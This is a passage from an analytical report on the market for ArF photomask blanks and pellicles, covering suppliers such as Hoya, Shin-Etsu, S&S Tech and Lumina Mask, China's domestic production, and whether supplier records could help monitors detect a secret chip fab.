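Shin-Etsu started making blanks in 2009, much later than Hoya, at its Naoetsu plant on Japan's north-west coast. It added a second plant at Takefu, in Fukui Prefecture, in 2016. According to Stark, in *Shin-Etsu to Invest $ 125 Million in Photomask Blanks Plant*, Naoetsu makes general-purpose ArF blanks, the core of the business, and Takefu makes the cutting-edge ones. A $125 million investment was to raise total capacity by 30%, with work at Naoetsu due to finish by the end of 2019 and at Takefu by April 2021.

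This division could help inspectors because, if Shin-Etsu still keeps to it, the shipping records of one plant would cover most of its blanks for the finest ArF layers. Shin-Etsu is building a new base for lithography materials at Isesaki, north of Tokyo, and expects to spend about 83 billion yen by the end of the first phase in 2026 (Shin-Etsu Chemical). It has listed blanks among its lithography materials but has not announced that it will make them there.

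Shin-Etsu sells the types of blank that a fab without EUV needs for its difficult layers. The company offers OMOG binary blanks and phase-shift blanks for both ArF and KrF scanners (Shin-Etsu Chemical). HK01 lists OMOG, high-transmission phase-shift and high-durability phase-shift blanks as the types used for processes below 28 nm, and reports that Chinese makers still can't supply most of them. Shin-Etsu does not publish figures for its blank sales to China.

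HK01 also reports that Shin-Etsu developed its KrF and ArF blanks alongside deposition machines from ULVAC. If that is right, ULVAC supplies equipment to a competitor of its own subsidiary, ULVAC Coating, and ULVAC's machine sales records might show who else is trying to make ArF blanks.

### S&S Tech

The main alternative outside Japan is S&S Tech, which is based in Daegu, South Korea, and has 335 employees. Its *Investors Relations* (2026) reports revenue of 243 billion won for 2025, with about 70% of sales exported and more than 30 customers worldwide. The company makes all its optical blanks in Daegu, and its Yongin centre, which opened in October 2025, is for EUV products.

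S&S Tech sells fewer chip blanks than those totals suggest. DS Investment & Securities estimated that blanks for chips would bring in 80.5 billion won in 2025, about a third of the total, and blanks for display panels 160.5 billion won. The split is a forecast, but the broker's forecast for total revenue was almost exactly right. Exports were 70% of revenue, or about 170 billion won, so even if S&S Tech exported every chip blank it made, about 90 billion won of its exports would still have been other products, mostly display blanks. The export share therefore gives no useful estimate of its chip-blank sales to China.

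Other evidence connects S&S Tech to Chinese chipmakers. In October 2020 the broker SK Securities named Samsung and SMIC among the company's main customers. Samsung and a related shareholder also own 8% of the company. In July 2024 an analyst at the same broker attributed S&S Tech's continued growth to strong Chinese demand for blanks (The Asia Business Daily's *[Special Stock] SNS Tech, 'EUV Earnings Reflection Delay', Down 9.48%*). DS Investment & Securities wrote in 2025 that Chinese customers had filled the order book into early 2026, but this may refer only to display blanks, which the previous sentence in its report discusses. It also reported that S&S Tech's DUV lines were running at full capacity and that, as at Hoya, growth was coming from better products instead of more plates.

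It is less certain how fine S&S Tech's ArF blanks go. HK01 reports that the company competes well in chromium blanks and KrF phase-shift blanks, but that its ArF phase-shift blanks have reached only about the 55 nm generation. S&S Tech's own presentation can't confirm or refute this because it includes no chip processes or ArF sales figures. Komachine, a Korean directory of industrial companies, lists ArF phase-shift and hard-mask blanks among S&S Tech's products, for patterns from hundreds down to tens of nanometres, which is consistent with 55 nm.

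The 55 nm figure probably reflects which blanks customers have accepted more than what S&S Tech could make. HK01 describes how far the company has penetrated the market, in an article mainly about China. S&S Tech's EUV blanks, which are harder to make, have also reached final evaluation at Samsung, so the company may well be able to make ArF blanks for processes finer than 55 nm. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two products use different films. Inspectors would be unwise to leave S&S Tech out of a monitoring scheme based on one press report.

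### ULVAC Coating and AGC

ULVAC Coating, based in Chichibu, north-west of Tokyo, already had ArF phase-shift blanks in 2017. That year, ULVAC wrote that it hoped to gain market share by improving its ArF and KrF phase-shift blanks for the high-end market. It is unclear whether the company succeeded. ULVAC still sells blanks for both chips and displays, but it doesn't publish its ArF sales or say which processes use its blanks.

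ULVAC Coating's connection to China could matter more than its size. It has subsidiaries in Taiwan and in Hefei, China (ULVAC), and the group's company history mentions a plan to make blanks in China (ULVAC). These may be for display panels, since ULVAC Coating also makes large display blanks. If the Hefei subsidiary made ArF blanks, it could sell them to a Chinese mask shop without any blank crossing a border. Japanese customs would then have no record of the sale, and Japan's government would have to get the information from the parent company.

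Market researchers include AGC, the second-largest maker of EUV blanks, in their lists of blank makers. Those lists combine EUV and DUV blanks, so they don't show that AGC still sells ArF blanks. HK01 names only Hoya, Shin-Etsu and S&S Tech as foreign suppliers of optical blanks to Chinese buyers. AGC may now supply only quartz for ArF lithography.

### How concentrated the market is

None of these companies publishes a figure for its share of the ArF market. Hoya comes closest with a chart of its estimated DUV share in its annual review, but the text gives no number. Even an exact reading of the chart would not give Hoya's ArF share, because DUV also includes KrF and i-line blanks.

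QYResearch's *Mask Blanks - Global Market Share and Ranking* puts the five largest makers' combined share at more than 90% of a market worth $3.16 billion in 2024. That market includes blanks for display panels and circuit boards, and chips account for only about 55% of it. The report's public summary doesn't separate ArF from KrF, so it doesn't show each maker's share of ArF blanks.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the American antitrust agencies treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. The midpoints of the estimates for EUV blanks, 72.5% for Hoya and 22.5% for AGC, give

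72.5² + 22.5² = 5,256 + 506 ≈ 5,760

The two shares add up to 95%, close to the 93.7% of 2024 sales that a separate market report, *EUV光罩基板的全球市場*, attributes to the two largest makers.

For ArF, the sum of squared market shares can be calculated only as a range. If "almost all" of China's ArF blanks means 95%, the sum is smallest, at about 4,500, when Hoya and Shin-Etsu each have 47.5%. It would be about 8,100 if one had 90% and the other 5%. ArF sales to China are therefore highly concentrated under any plausible split, but might be more or less concentrated than the EUV market.

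The same calculation can be done by country, counting all firms headquartered in one country as a single seller. This version is more useful for monitoring because one government could require all of those firms to report.

| Market | Shares used | Sum by firm | Sum by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV blanks, worldwide | Hoya 72.5%, AGC 22.5% | About 5,760 | About 9,000 |
| ArF blanks sold in China | Hoya and Shin-Etsu together, assumed 95% | About 4,500 to 8,100 | About 9,000 |
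| All blanks, worldwide | Top five over 90% (2024); Japanese firms about 90% (2020) | At least 1,620 | About 8,100 |

SK Securities put Japanese makers such as Hoya, Shin-Etsu and ULVAC Coating at around 90% of the blank market in 2020. Japan's share may have fallen since then, because South Korea's S&S Tech has more than doubled its revenue since 2021.

The one public estimate of how many plates these shares represent is hard to believe. Jia Songtao, product director of the Chinese blank maker Zhongke Zhuoer, told HK01 that China needs about 120,000 blanks a month. That is 1.44 million a year, nearly two and a half times the number of masks that the eBeam Initiative's survey counted for 2018. Chinese demand has grown since then, but the estimate probably also includes plates for chip packaging and other simple masks that the survey left out. It can't be used to work out how many ArF blanks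 China buys.

A high concentration score does not mean that suppliers would notice a secret order. Economists use the score to judge whether sellers could raise prices, which depends mostly on the largest firms, but a secret fab needs only one willing seller. If Hoya and Shin-Etsu reported every sale and a third company with 3% of the market did not, the fab would buy from the third company, provided its blanks were good enough.

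### Makers, qualified makers and governments

Claims that "only a few companies" make mask blanks can mean very different things. MarketPublishers' *Global Blank Mask (Photomask Substrates) Market 2026* lists eight companies that make blanks of any kind: Hoya, Shin-Etsu, S&S Tech, AGC, ULVAC Coating, Telic, Shenzhen Longtu and Changzhou Fusion New Material, the Chinese owner of Lumina Mask (formerly an SK Enpulse business). Longtu's inclusion looks like a mistake, because Guanshi describes it as a maker of finished masks. But HK01 names Chinese blank makers that are missing from the list, including Hunan Shaoguang and Zhongke Zhuoer. Around ten firms is a fair estimate, and the number is growing.

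Far fewer companies have shown that they can supply blanks for the finest ArF layers. HK01 reports that Hoya's and Shin-Etsu's best blanks have only a few defects of 50 nm or larger, sometimes almost none, and that quality hardly varies from batch to batch. The public evidence is good for those two companies and incomplete for S&S Tech and ULVAC Coating, so at least two and perhaps four suppliers outside China are qualified.

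A secret fab could buy the blanks for its coarser layers from Korean or Chinese makers, and would then order fewer of the best blanks than the number of masks its chips require. Inspectors who estimated production from a supplier's sales and a standard number of masks per chip would get the wrong answer.

The two firms with strong evidence of supplying the finest ArF blanks are both headquartered in Japan, so the Japanese government has authority over nearly all foreign supply of those blanks. South Korea would be the next most important government, because S&S Tech is based there. Singapore also matters, because blanks from Hoya's plant there leave through Singapore's customs, not Japan's, and Japanese officials would have to ask Hoya or Singapore for the records.

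An agreement to monitor ArF blanks would therefore depend mainly on Japan's cooperation. That makes it simpler to negotiate than a scheme covering ten suppliers in five countries, but also more fragile. If Japan left the agreement, or its government chose not to press its companies for records, there would be little else to monitor. The agreement would also fail if the secret fab were in Japan, because the government best placed to demand the records would have a reason to hide them.

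### From blank maker to finished chip

Several companies usually handle an ArF blank before it is used to make a chip. The maker may sell it directly or through a sales company. Shin-Etsu, for example, handles American enquiries through its subsidiary MicroSi. If the sales company belongs to the maker's group, the maker can still find out who bought the blank. An independent distributor could resell standard six-inch blanks without telling the maker, although a buyer who needed the best grades would probably want the maker's technical support.

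The plate then goes to a mask shop. Hoya describes its customers as chip foundries and chip manufacturers, while HK01 says blank makers sell to mask shops. Both can be right, because many of the largest mask shops belong to chipmakers. Guanshi, citing the industry association SEMI, reports that in-house shops hold about 65% of the world market for chip masks and independent shops hold 35%. It adds that Intel, Samsung, TSMC and SMIC make most of their own masks for processes below 28 nm.

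A mask blank has no pattern when it reaches the mask shop, so its maker cannot tell which chip it will be used to make. Whether the maker can tell which fab will use the finished mask depends on who owns the shop.

If a mask shop belongs to a chipmaker, the blank maker knows whose fabs will use the masks, but not which building or production line. For example, if Hoya sells blanks to SMIC's mask shop in Shanghai, it can't tell whether a given mask will go to a declared line or a hidden one, because the blanks for both would arrive in the same delivery. A secret line inside a declared company is therefore the hardest case to detect from supplier records, since only the total quantity might look odd.

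If the mask shop is independent, the blank maker may not know which fab will receive the mask. Guanshi plans to make 12,450 masks a year, of which 2,650 would be ArF phase-shift masks, including those for immersion. A secret fab's order for 60 of these would be a little over 2% of the ArF total, and the shop could buy the blanks as part of its normal purchases. Independent shops also have a commercial reason not to tell blank suppliers about their customers' projects. Guanshi argues that chip designers prefer such shops because they keep designs away from chipmakers.

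Chipmakers are sending more ArF work to independent shops. According to the Japanese mask maker Tekscend, demand for AI chips is straining chipmakers' capacity, so they are keeping their most advanced EUV masks in-house and sending more conventional ones to outside suppliers (Wang 2026, *AI boom drives photomask outsourcing despite IP fears, Tekscend says*). As this continues, makers of ArF blanks will probably know less about where their plates end up, though the independent shops will know more.

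A secret fab could avoid an outside mask shop by setting up its own. The blank maker would then gain a new customer, which should be easier to notice than a small increase in an old customer's orders. But new Chinese mask shops are no longer unusual, and one built for a secret fab could present itself as another of these. HK01 counts more than fifteen independent mask shops in China, up from four or five before 2020, and some of the newcomers are spending billions of yuan on lines that reach 28 nm.

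HK01 describes blank makers as having few customers and long testing periods, in which a single bad plate can put a customer off for months. Before selling high-end plates in quantity to a new shop, the blank maker would still learn which film the shop wanted, how many defects it could accept and roughly how fine its masks were. These requirements would reveal the quality of the masks, but not always the generation of the chips. Because of multipatterning, some masks for a 7-nanometre-class chip have line widths similar to those for a much older process. The masks differ mainly in how accurately the shop places the pattern, and much of that accuracy depends on its own machines.

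HK01 reports that Japanese suppliers have begun asking some Chinese buyers for more detail about the end use of ArF blanks. An in-house mask shop should know the end use, although its owner may tell it what to say. An independent shop can report only what its customer has told it.

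## China's own production of ArF blanks

Foreign sales records can reveal a secret Chinese fab only while the fab has to buy its blanks abroad. China is the main example of a country that makes advanced chips without EUV, so its ability to make its own blanks largely determines how long Japanese and Korean sales records will be useful. Chinese factories currently make few blanks, and almost none for the finest ArF layers. But in March 2026 a Chinese company took over a South Korean factory that makes ArF blanks, and it plans to make blanks in Shanghai too.

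### Demand and capacity

Jia Songtao of Zhongke Zhuoer put Chinese demand at about 120,000 blanks a month and told HK01 that Chinese makers can produce only 2,000 to 3,000, or about 2% of that. Jia has an interest in claiming a wide gap, because it helps a blank maker attract investors and subsidies. He may have overstated demand, left out some of his competitors' capacity, or both.

Other estimates of Chinese demand are in money, not plates. Fusion New Material, the solar materials company that bought the Korean factory, publishes one under its Chinese name. 聚和材料 (2026) cites the consultancy CIC, which valued Chinese demand for blanks at 2.9 billion yuan in 2024 and expects 7.6 billion in 2029. Fusion is no more neutral than Jia, since it is raising money for a blank plant. At the broker Tianfeng Securities, 孙 and 敖 (2026), in *光伏银浆龙头，拟收购 Blank Mask 资产*, worked backwards from sales of finished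 masks, which they put at 18.7 billion yuan for chips in 2025. They assumed that 40–50% of a mask's price covers production costs, that materials make up 50–60% of those costs, and that blanks make up about 90% of the materials. The low end is

18.7 billion × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.90 ≈ 3.4 billion yuan

and the high end is about 5.0 billion.

The estimates by number of plates and by value are consistent only if most of the plates are cheap, simple ones. Dividing 2.9 billion yuan by Jia's 1.44 million blanks a year gives about 2,000 yuan each, or less than $300. By HK01's figures, an ordinary DUV blank costs around $10,000, and at that price 2.9 billion yuan would buy only about 41,000 a year.

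Lawful demand for good blanks is better estimated from masks used in wafer fabs, which account for only 10 billion of the 18.7 billion yuan. The Tianfeng method then gives 1.8 to 2.7 billion yuan for their blanks, enough for 25,000 to 38,000 plates a year at $10,000 each, or twice as many at $5,000. Some of those plates are for KrF and i-line scanners, but market figures may undercount the masks that chipmakers such as SMIC make for themselves. China probably needs tens of thousands of ArF blanks a year, so a secret fab would have far fewer lawful orders to hide its purchases among than Jia's total suggests.

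### The Korean factory that became Lumina Mask

SKC, a South Korean materials company in the same business group as the memory maker SK Hynix, built the factory in Cheonan, south of Seoul, between April and December 2019. It cost about 43 billion won, according to Hwang's *SKC Accelerates High-End Domestic Production of Semiconductor Process Core Material 'Blank Mask'*. SKC wanted to replace imports from Japan, and the project became more urgent in July 2019, when Japan tightened controls on exports of several chip materials to South Korea. In 2020, SKC was testing prototypes with Korean customers and expected to start mass production later that year, according to Asia Economy's *SKC to Mass-Produce 'Blank Masks' in H2 Previously Dependent on Japanese Imports*.

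Sales were still tiny in 2024, when the blank business, by then part of SKC's subsidiary SK Enpulse, had revenue of 4.3 million yuan (about $600,000) and an operating loss of 5.1 million yuan. That revenue equals about 60 blanks at $10,000 each, or about 600 at $1,000 each. The factory had a wealthy parent and a large memory maker in the same group, yet it was selling almost nothing five years after it was finished. A newcomer in China would probably also wait a long time for significant sales, although the government could shorten the wait by ordering chipmakers to buy domestic blanks.

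Fusion agreed to buy the business in September 2025 for 68 billion won, or $49 million (Tang (2025), in *China’s Fusion New Material Gains on Plan to Buy Chip Raw Material*). Fusion's main product is the silver paste printed on solar cells to carry the current. It was to hold at least 95% of the business, with an investment firm as its partner, and the sale covered the land, buildings, equipment, stock, patents and staff. SKC was reorganising, and in October it announced that it would absorb the rest of SK Enpulse, which would bring it about 380 billion won in cash and other assets.

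The price was about 350 million yuan, roughly 80 times the business's 2024 revenue, so Fusion was clearly paying for the factory and its know-how, not for existing sales. The accounts support this. The sale closed on 31 March 2026, and Fusion recorded only 12 million yuan of goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer can't assign to identifiable assets (Yao (2026), in *主业盈利超预期，国产空白掩模版龙头未来可期*). Fusion now owns 96.88% of a holding company in Wuxi, near Shanghai, and a subsidiary of that company owns all of the Korean business, now called Lumina Mask.

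#### What it sells, and to whom

Fusion's summary of its annual report mentions only ArF and KrF blanks, without naming films or customers. 孙 and 敖 write that the products are mainly phase-shift blanks and, citing SK Enpulse's website, that the range includes immersion blanks. They list SK Hynix, TMC (probably Taiwan Mask Corporation) and three Chinese mask shops, Xinrui, Disi Microelectronics and Zhongwei Mask, among the customers that have approved the blanks for volume production. They do not mention OMOG among the products.

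The customer list is limited evidence about ArF blanks, because the brokers do not say which customer approved which product, and a mask shop can approve a KrF blank without trying an ArF one. Guanshi told the Shanghai exchange that Disi can make masks for 90 nm and coarser processes, and that its 40 nm line, which opened in July 2024, is still in development. Zhongwei makes masks for 130 nm and coarser, and is working towards 40 nm. Neither company has much need yet for the blanks that a 7-nanometre-class process requires for its finest layers. SK Hynix makes very fine chips, but it could be using Lumina Mask's blanks only for coarser layers.

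In *2026年一季报点评*, from the broker Soochow Securities, 曾, 郭 and 徐 (2026) write that Fusion plans to use the Korean factory's full capacity and add a production base in Shanghai, for which it has already ordered the first equipment. They also call the acquired business highly profitable, which is hard to reconcile with its loss in 2024. Yao reports that Fusion applied in January 2026 to list shares in Hong Kong, partly to pay for a blank plant in China with a planned capacity of 40,000 blanks in two phases. Yao doesn't say whether that means per month or per year. If it is per year, the plant could make about 3,300 a month, which would more than double the Chinese capacity that Jia described. If it is per month, the plant's capacity would be a third of Jia's estimate of total demand, which seems too ambitious for a company whose Korean factory sold so little in 2024.

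#### Did South Korea review the sale?

孙 and 敖 warned in January 2026 that the purchase still needed approvals from, or filings with, the Chinese government and foreign authorities. It closed ten weeks later, so Fusion presumably obtained whatever it needed. The brokers' accounts of the closing do not name any Korean agency that reviewed it. South Korean law requires a government review when a foreign buyer takes over technology on a list of national core technologies, but it is unclear whether anything in the Cheonan factory was on that list. The South Korean government may have judged that a small loss-making business was not worth protecting, or it may only have registered the purchase as a foreign investment.

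The factory's location still matters more to inspectors than its ownership. While Lumina Mask makes its blanks in Cheonan, every plate for a Chinese customer has to be exported from Korea, and the Korean government can demand the company's records. Chinese ownership makes a discreet request harder, because the parent company would soon learn of it. Once a line in Shanghai works, Fusion could supply a Chinese mask shop without creating any record abroad. An agreement that covered only exports from Cheonan would miss those sales.

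### The makers inside China

HK01 reports that only a handful of Chinese companies make blanks seriously, and names two, Hunan Shaoguang and Zhongke Zhuoer. Investment has gone mostly to mask shops, which are far more numerous. Guanshi's mask line in Ningbo will cost about 2 billion yuan, Xinrui's in Guangzhou 3.1 billion, and SMIC's new one in Shanghai 5.8 billion. Guanshi also mentions a 12-billion-yuan mask project in Anhui province that started construction in October 2025. By comparison, Fusion paid about 350 million yuan for an entire blank business.

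HK01 explains that a mask shop can buy machines and good blanks and start work, while a blank maker has to get the glass, polishing, films and resist right together. An engineer who used to work for a Japanese supplier in China told HK01 that many polishing settings are unpublished, and that a maker has to work through ten thousand plates to develop a feel for them. At Jia's figure of 2,000 to 3,000 plates a month, the whole Chinese industry would need four or five months to make that many.

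The film is harder still, and HK01 expects Chinese makers of phase-shift films to depend on foreign deposition equipment, particularly ULVAC's, in the short term. Resist may be less of an obstacle. Until 2020 China imported almost all the electron-beam resist used by its mask shops, but Chinese companies have since started to supply some.

No public evidence confirms an ArF product from either Hunan Shaoguang or Zhongke Zhuoer. HK01 reports that Chinese makers as a group have reached chromium binary blanks and KrF phase-shift blanks. Fusion must publish accounts because its shares trade in Shanghai, so its Korean factory is better documented than Shaoguang or Zhuoer. The Korean factory is also the only Chinese-owned one with reported sales of ArF blanks.

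#### How large the quality gap is

An executive at a Chinese blank company, who spoke anonymously to HK01, gave the most specific comparison with Japanese blanks, which was of defect densities.

| Type of blank | Position of makers in China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium binary and low-end KrF | Best batches have three to five times as many defects | Executive quoted by HK01 |
| ArF phase-shift | About ten times as many defects | Executive quoted by HK01 |
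| OMOG | Largely missing | HK01's writer |
| High-transmission and high-durability phase-shift | Largely missing | HK01's writer |
| EUV | None | Executive quoted by HK01 |

These are one executive's impressions, unsupported by measurements, and the factor of ten is only a rough estimate. The executive said they reflected feedback from suppliers and customers, which someone in that job would hear. The direction of any bias is unclear, because an executive seeking customers would play down such a gap, while one seeking subsidies would exaggerate it.

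孙 and 敖 also describe Chinese production of ArF phase-shift and OMOG blanks as being at an early stage. But their account of the Chinese market matches HK01's almost word for word in places, so the two probably share a source. The broker Dongxing Securities puts China's self-sufficiency in high-end blanks below 3%, according to udn's *預防光罩被卡脖子！大基金三期再度出手* (2025), a Taiwanese news report. This may be the figure that Guanshi and HK01 give for high-end masks, mistakenly applied to blanks. The evidence all points to a large gap, but it comes from very few independent sources.

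Consistency may be a bigger problem than average quality. According to HK01, of ten plates from one Chinese maker, two or three may have excellent measurements while the rest drift out of specification. Hoya's plates all stay close to the same values. A commercial mask shop can't work with plates that vary as much as the Chinese maker's, because it adjusts its etching for a particular film and expects the next plate to behave the same way. A secret fab, however, could measure every plate and keep only the good ones.

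### Quartz and polished plates

A Chinese blank is not fully domestic if its glass comes from abroad. HK01 reports that lithography needs glass that is 99.9999999% pure, or one part of impurity per billion, while leading Chinese quartz companies such as Feilihua and Pacific Quartz mostly reach 99.999%, which is ten thousand times as much impurity. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because glass melted from natural quartz is never as pure as glass grown from a vapour, and HK01 does not say which kind the 99.999% describes. Udn names Corning of the United States, Heraeus of Germany and Shin-Etsu as supplying nearly all of China's needs.

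The Chinese state has started to invest in this step. In late 2025 Guotou Jixin, a vehicle of the third national chip fund, put 100 million yuan into Nantong Crystal for a 25% stake. Nantong Crystal makes synthetic quartz by vapour deposition, and its general manager, Qian Yigang, has repeatedly named photomasks as a target. The cable maker Zhongtian Technology owns 60% of the company. It also makes optical fibre, and fibre makers grow their silica from a flame much as Shin-Etsu grows its mask glass, so Zhongtian's experience may help. But fibre does not need to survive years of ArF laser pulses or have the low birefringence that immersion requires.

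Guotou Jixin's stake in Nantong Crystal shows the government's intention more than its progress. It committed about 0.14% of its 71 billion yuan, and udn does not report that Nantong Crystal has sold any ArF-grade glass. If Nantong Crystal succeeds, China would no longer need the foreign quartz that inspectors might otherwise track through sales.

China seems to have made more progress in polishing. Jia told HK01 that Zhongke Zhuoer sells polished plates to Hoya, Shin-Etsu and S&S Tech, and that its plates measure better than Hoya's in some respects. If the sales are real, they are better evidence of quality than his comparison, because those buyers inspect every plate they coat and would not keep buying bad ones. HK01 does not say how many plates they buy or what they use them for. Hoya might be coating them for i-line masks, which have much looser tolerances than ArF immersion masks. The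 plates may also start as imported quartz, since HK01 describes the work as contract processing.

These sales slightly complicate monitoring. A company that polishes plates for Hoya can also polish them for a hidden coating line, and nobody outside China would see those plates. Inspectors who counted only finished blanks arriving from Japan would miss them, though the plates would still have to be coated with films.

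### Could a secret fab rely on Chinese blanks?

The argument that domestic production could supply a secret fab starts with quantity. Chinese makers can produce 24,000 to 36,000 blanks a year by Jia's estimate, while a secret fab with one or two designs would need a few hundred, around 1% of national capacity. No foreign seller would know about these purchases. On this view, quantity stopped being an obstacle some time ago, and the quality of Chinese blanks is the only reason a secret fab still has to buy abroad.

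The weakness of this argument is that most of the capacity is for chromium and KrF blanks, which suit only a chip's coarser layers. A secret fab could probably already buy all of those it needs in China. For the finest layers it would need ArF phase-shift or OMOG blanks, and nobody has published a figure for China's capacity to make either. Lumina Mask's Korean factory might make enough phase-shift blanks for one fab, but the fab would have to import them.

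Suppose, though, that a Chinese maker can produce ArF blanks with ten times the Japanese defect density. Whether a fab could use them depends heavily on how many defects on a Japanese blank are fatal, meaning that the mask shop can't repair them or hide them under opaque film. By the earlier e^(−D) formula for defects that fall at random, a mask shop that wants 60 good masks would need:

| Fatal defects per Japanese blank | Japanese blanks needed | Fatal defects per Chinese blank | Chinese blanks needed |
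|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67 | 1 | 163 |
| 0.3 | 81 | 3 | About 1,200 |
| 0.5 | 99 | 5 | About 8,900 |

In the first row, poor blanks are a minor problem. The shop would start about 100 extra masks, and if each takes ten hours to write, that is about forty days' work for one electron-beam machine. In the last row, the shop would need more blanks than Chinese makers can produce in three months. The factor of ten therefore does not settle the question. Hoya, Shin-Etsu and their largest customers probably know the missing number, but they have little reason to publish it.

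The secret fab is probably better off than the last two rows suggest, because Chinese plates vary so much in quality. If a quarter of them match Japanese quality, as HK01's account of two or three good plates in ten implies, the mask shop could inspect about 270 plates and find 67 good ones before writing any masks. The rejected plates would cost money but take no time on the mask writer. A government with a strategic programme might accept a 75% rejection rate, though a commercial mask shop would not.

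Sorting only works if the shop can detect the defects, which would require inspection machines like those Lasertec and KLA sell. China's own tools are still far from replacing them. HK01 mentions a Shanghai company that presented an EUV blank inspection system at a 2024 workshop, but describes it as a laboratory prototype. Sales records for inspection machines might therefore stay useful for longer than sales records for blanks.

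The strongest objection to the argument from quantity is that poor blanks ruin yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Defects that the mask shop finds waste blanks and writing time but don't reduce yield, because they never reach the wafer. The objection does hold for defects that the shop misses, especially for large AI chips, and for errors that affect the whole plate. The shop can measure a film's phase before it writes the mask, but it learns the full effect of uneven stress, which spoils the alignment between masks, only after etching.

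A government might still accept a poor yield. If the yield fell from 40% to 20%, the fab would have to process twice as many wafers to make the same number of chips, using about twice the scanner time, chemicals and electricity. That would make the fab more expensive and easier to find by other means, so bad blanks could help inspectors even when the blanks leave no trace abroad.

The lack of OMOG probably matters less than the defects. A fab can print many immersion layers with 6% phase-shift masks, and Lumina Mask sells that type for ArF. The fab would lose some contrast on lines that thin binary films print better, and its engineers would have to adjust each process to compensate. This would hinder a fab developing a new process more than one copying a process that already works.

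A secret fab's most practical plan would be to mix sources, using Chinese blanks for all the coarse and middle layers and Japanese blanks for the few layers where yield depends most on blank quality. A lawful mask shop could have bought the Japanese blanks in small numbers or years earlier. Foreign sellers would then see orders for perhaps a few dozen plates per design instead of the full set. Chinese production can weaken the evidence even if it doesn't match Hoya's, because each type of blank it replaces shrinks the order a foreign company might notice.

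That process will probably take several years for the finest layers. Lumina Mask's factory took five years to reach sales of a few million yuan, and the Shanghai line still has to install its equipment and pass its customers' tests. Fusion, however, starts with trained staff, patents and products that customers have already approved, which SKC did not have in 2019. Japan's policy could also shorten the time. A consultant to a Japanese supplier told HK01 that its head office has become steadily more cautious over the past two years about allocating ArF blanks to China. Mask shops that can't get enough Japanese blanks have a good reason to accept Chinese ones while the Chinese makers improve. Governments that want to use suppliers' records to detect a secret fab would therefore do better to let ordinary sales continue and ask for the records than to restrict sales.

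## Pellicles for ArF masks: how they work, how long they last and who makes them

A country that makes its own ArF blanks still has to keep dust off the finished masks. Laser light wears out the pellicles that do this, so a fab that prints more wafers from the same masks needs more pellicles but hardly any more blanks. In principle, this makes pellicle sales a better guide than blank sales to how many wafers a fab prints. But pellicles cost only a few hundred dollars each, several firms make them, and a fab could try to work without them.

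### How a pellicle keeps dust out of focus

A dust particle on the mask's pattern does more damage than one on a wafer, because it can print at every exposure instead of spoiling a single chip. The lens shrinks the particle fourfold along with the pattern, so a particle 100 nm wide leaves a mark about 25 nm wide, more than half the width of a 40 nm line. Like a missed defect in the blank, such a particle can ruin every large AI chip that the fab prints with that mask until somebody finds it.

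The pellicle stops such particles several millimetres away from the pattern. Each point of the pattern sends out a cone of light, which the lens gathers and brings back to a point on the wafer. The numerical aperture on the mask side is a quarter of the 1.35 on the wafer side, or about 0.34, so the lens collects light that leaves the pattern at up to 19.7° from the vertical. If the membrane is 6 mm from the pattern, the light from any one point has spread there into a disc with a diameter of

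2 × 6 mm × tan 19.7° ≈ 4.3 mm

A particle 50 µm wide, roughly the width of a fine hair, blocks about 0.014% of the light passing through that disc, or (0.05 ÷ 4.3)², so the printed line does not change measurably. The back of the mask needs no pellicle because the 6.35 mm thick glass keeps dust on that side out of focus too.

The membrane must also let nearly all the light through. Its front and back surfaces each reflect a little, and the two reflections cancel or reinforce each other depending on the thickness. They cancel when

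thickness = m × wavelength ÷ (2 × n)

where m is a whole number and n is the refractive index. For a polymer with an index of about 1.4, the best thicknesses are 69 nm apart. Halfway between them, transmission drops to about 89%. The film that Sakurai, Shirasaki and colleagues (1999), in *Pellicle for ArF excimer laser photolithography*, developed let through more than 99.5% of 193 nm light at its best thickness.

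### From polymer solution to mounted pellicle

Older pellicles used nitrocellulose, which breaks down under ArF light. According to a 1999 patent application, *Pellicle, Method of Preparing the Same and Exposure Method*, a 193 nm photon carries 6.4 electronvolts (147 kilocalories per mole), while the carbon-carbon bond in a polymer breaks at 104 kilocalories per mole, so a polymer that absorbs the light falls apart. Since the KrF generation, makers have used fluoropolymers, which have fluorine atoms in place of hydrogen along the chain and absorb very little deep ultraviolet light.

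The maker dissolves the polymer in a fluorinated solvent, typically at 2 to 10% by weight, and filters out impurities. It then pours the solution onto a smooth glass plate and spins the plate to spread the liquid into an even layer. A thinner solution or a faster spin gives a thinner film. Hot air or infrared light drives off the solvent, leaving a film that is usually 0.5 to 1 µm thick for ArF.

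Makers then attach the film to a frame, usually aluminium, with a silicone or fluoropolymer glue. Adhesive or double-sided tape on the opposite edge of the frame holds it to the mask. Some makers also coat the inside of the frame with a sticky layer to trap loose dust before it can reach the pattern.

The mask shop mounts the pellicle after the mask's last cleaning and inspection. A particle sealed inside can still fall onto the pattern, so the shop inspects the mask again after mounting and starts over if it finds one. The frame must also be flat, because pressing an uneven frame onto the plate bends the glass and moves the pattern. This matters more in multipatterning, where the patterns on two masks for the same layer may need to agree within about 4 nm. A fab without EUV therefore needs better frames and softer adhesives for its finest layers than an older ArF process does.

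### The polymers and their makers

The patent names two suitable polymers, Cytop from AGC (then called Asahi Glass) and Teflon AF from the American company DuPont and its Japanese joint venture with Mitsui. DuPont has since spun off its fluoropolymer business as Chemours. AGC's *New Fluoropolymer Developed as a Photoresist Material for Next-Next-Generation Semiconductors* (2001) confirms that AGC was supplying Cytop for both KrF and ArF pellicles at the time. The Belgian company Solvay developed a similar polymer, Hyflon AD, but it is unclear whether pellicle makers use it.

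There may therefore be fewer polymer makers than pellicle makers, but pellicles need far too little polymer for monitoring its makers to work as a substitute. A membrane 15 by 11.5 cm and 0.8 µm thick weighs about 0.03 grams. Even if 98% of the polymer flew off the spinning plate, a kilogram would make about 700 membranes. AGC also used Cytop in plastic optical fibre, so a buyer of a few kilograms could easily give an innocent explanation. The starting material in the patent was a special grade of Cytop that transmits ultraviolet light well. Sales of that grade would be more informative, though still tiny.

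### Why pellicles and masks wear out

Fluoropolymers resist 193 nm light, but not perfectly. *Laser-induced damage in pellicles at 193 nm* (1992) describes tests on pellicles designed for KrF light. They were also transparent at 193 nm, but long exposure gradually thinned them and finally made them burst.

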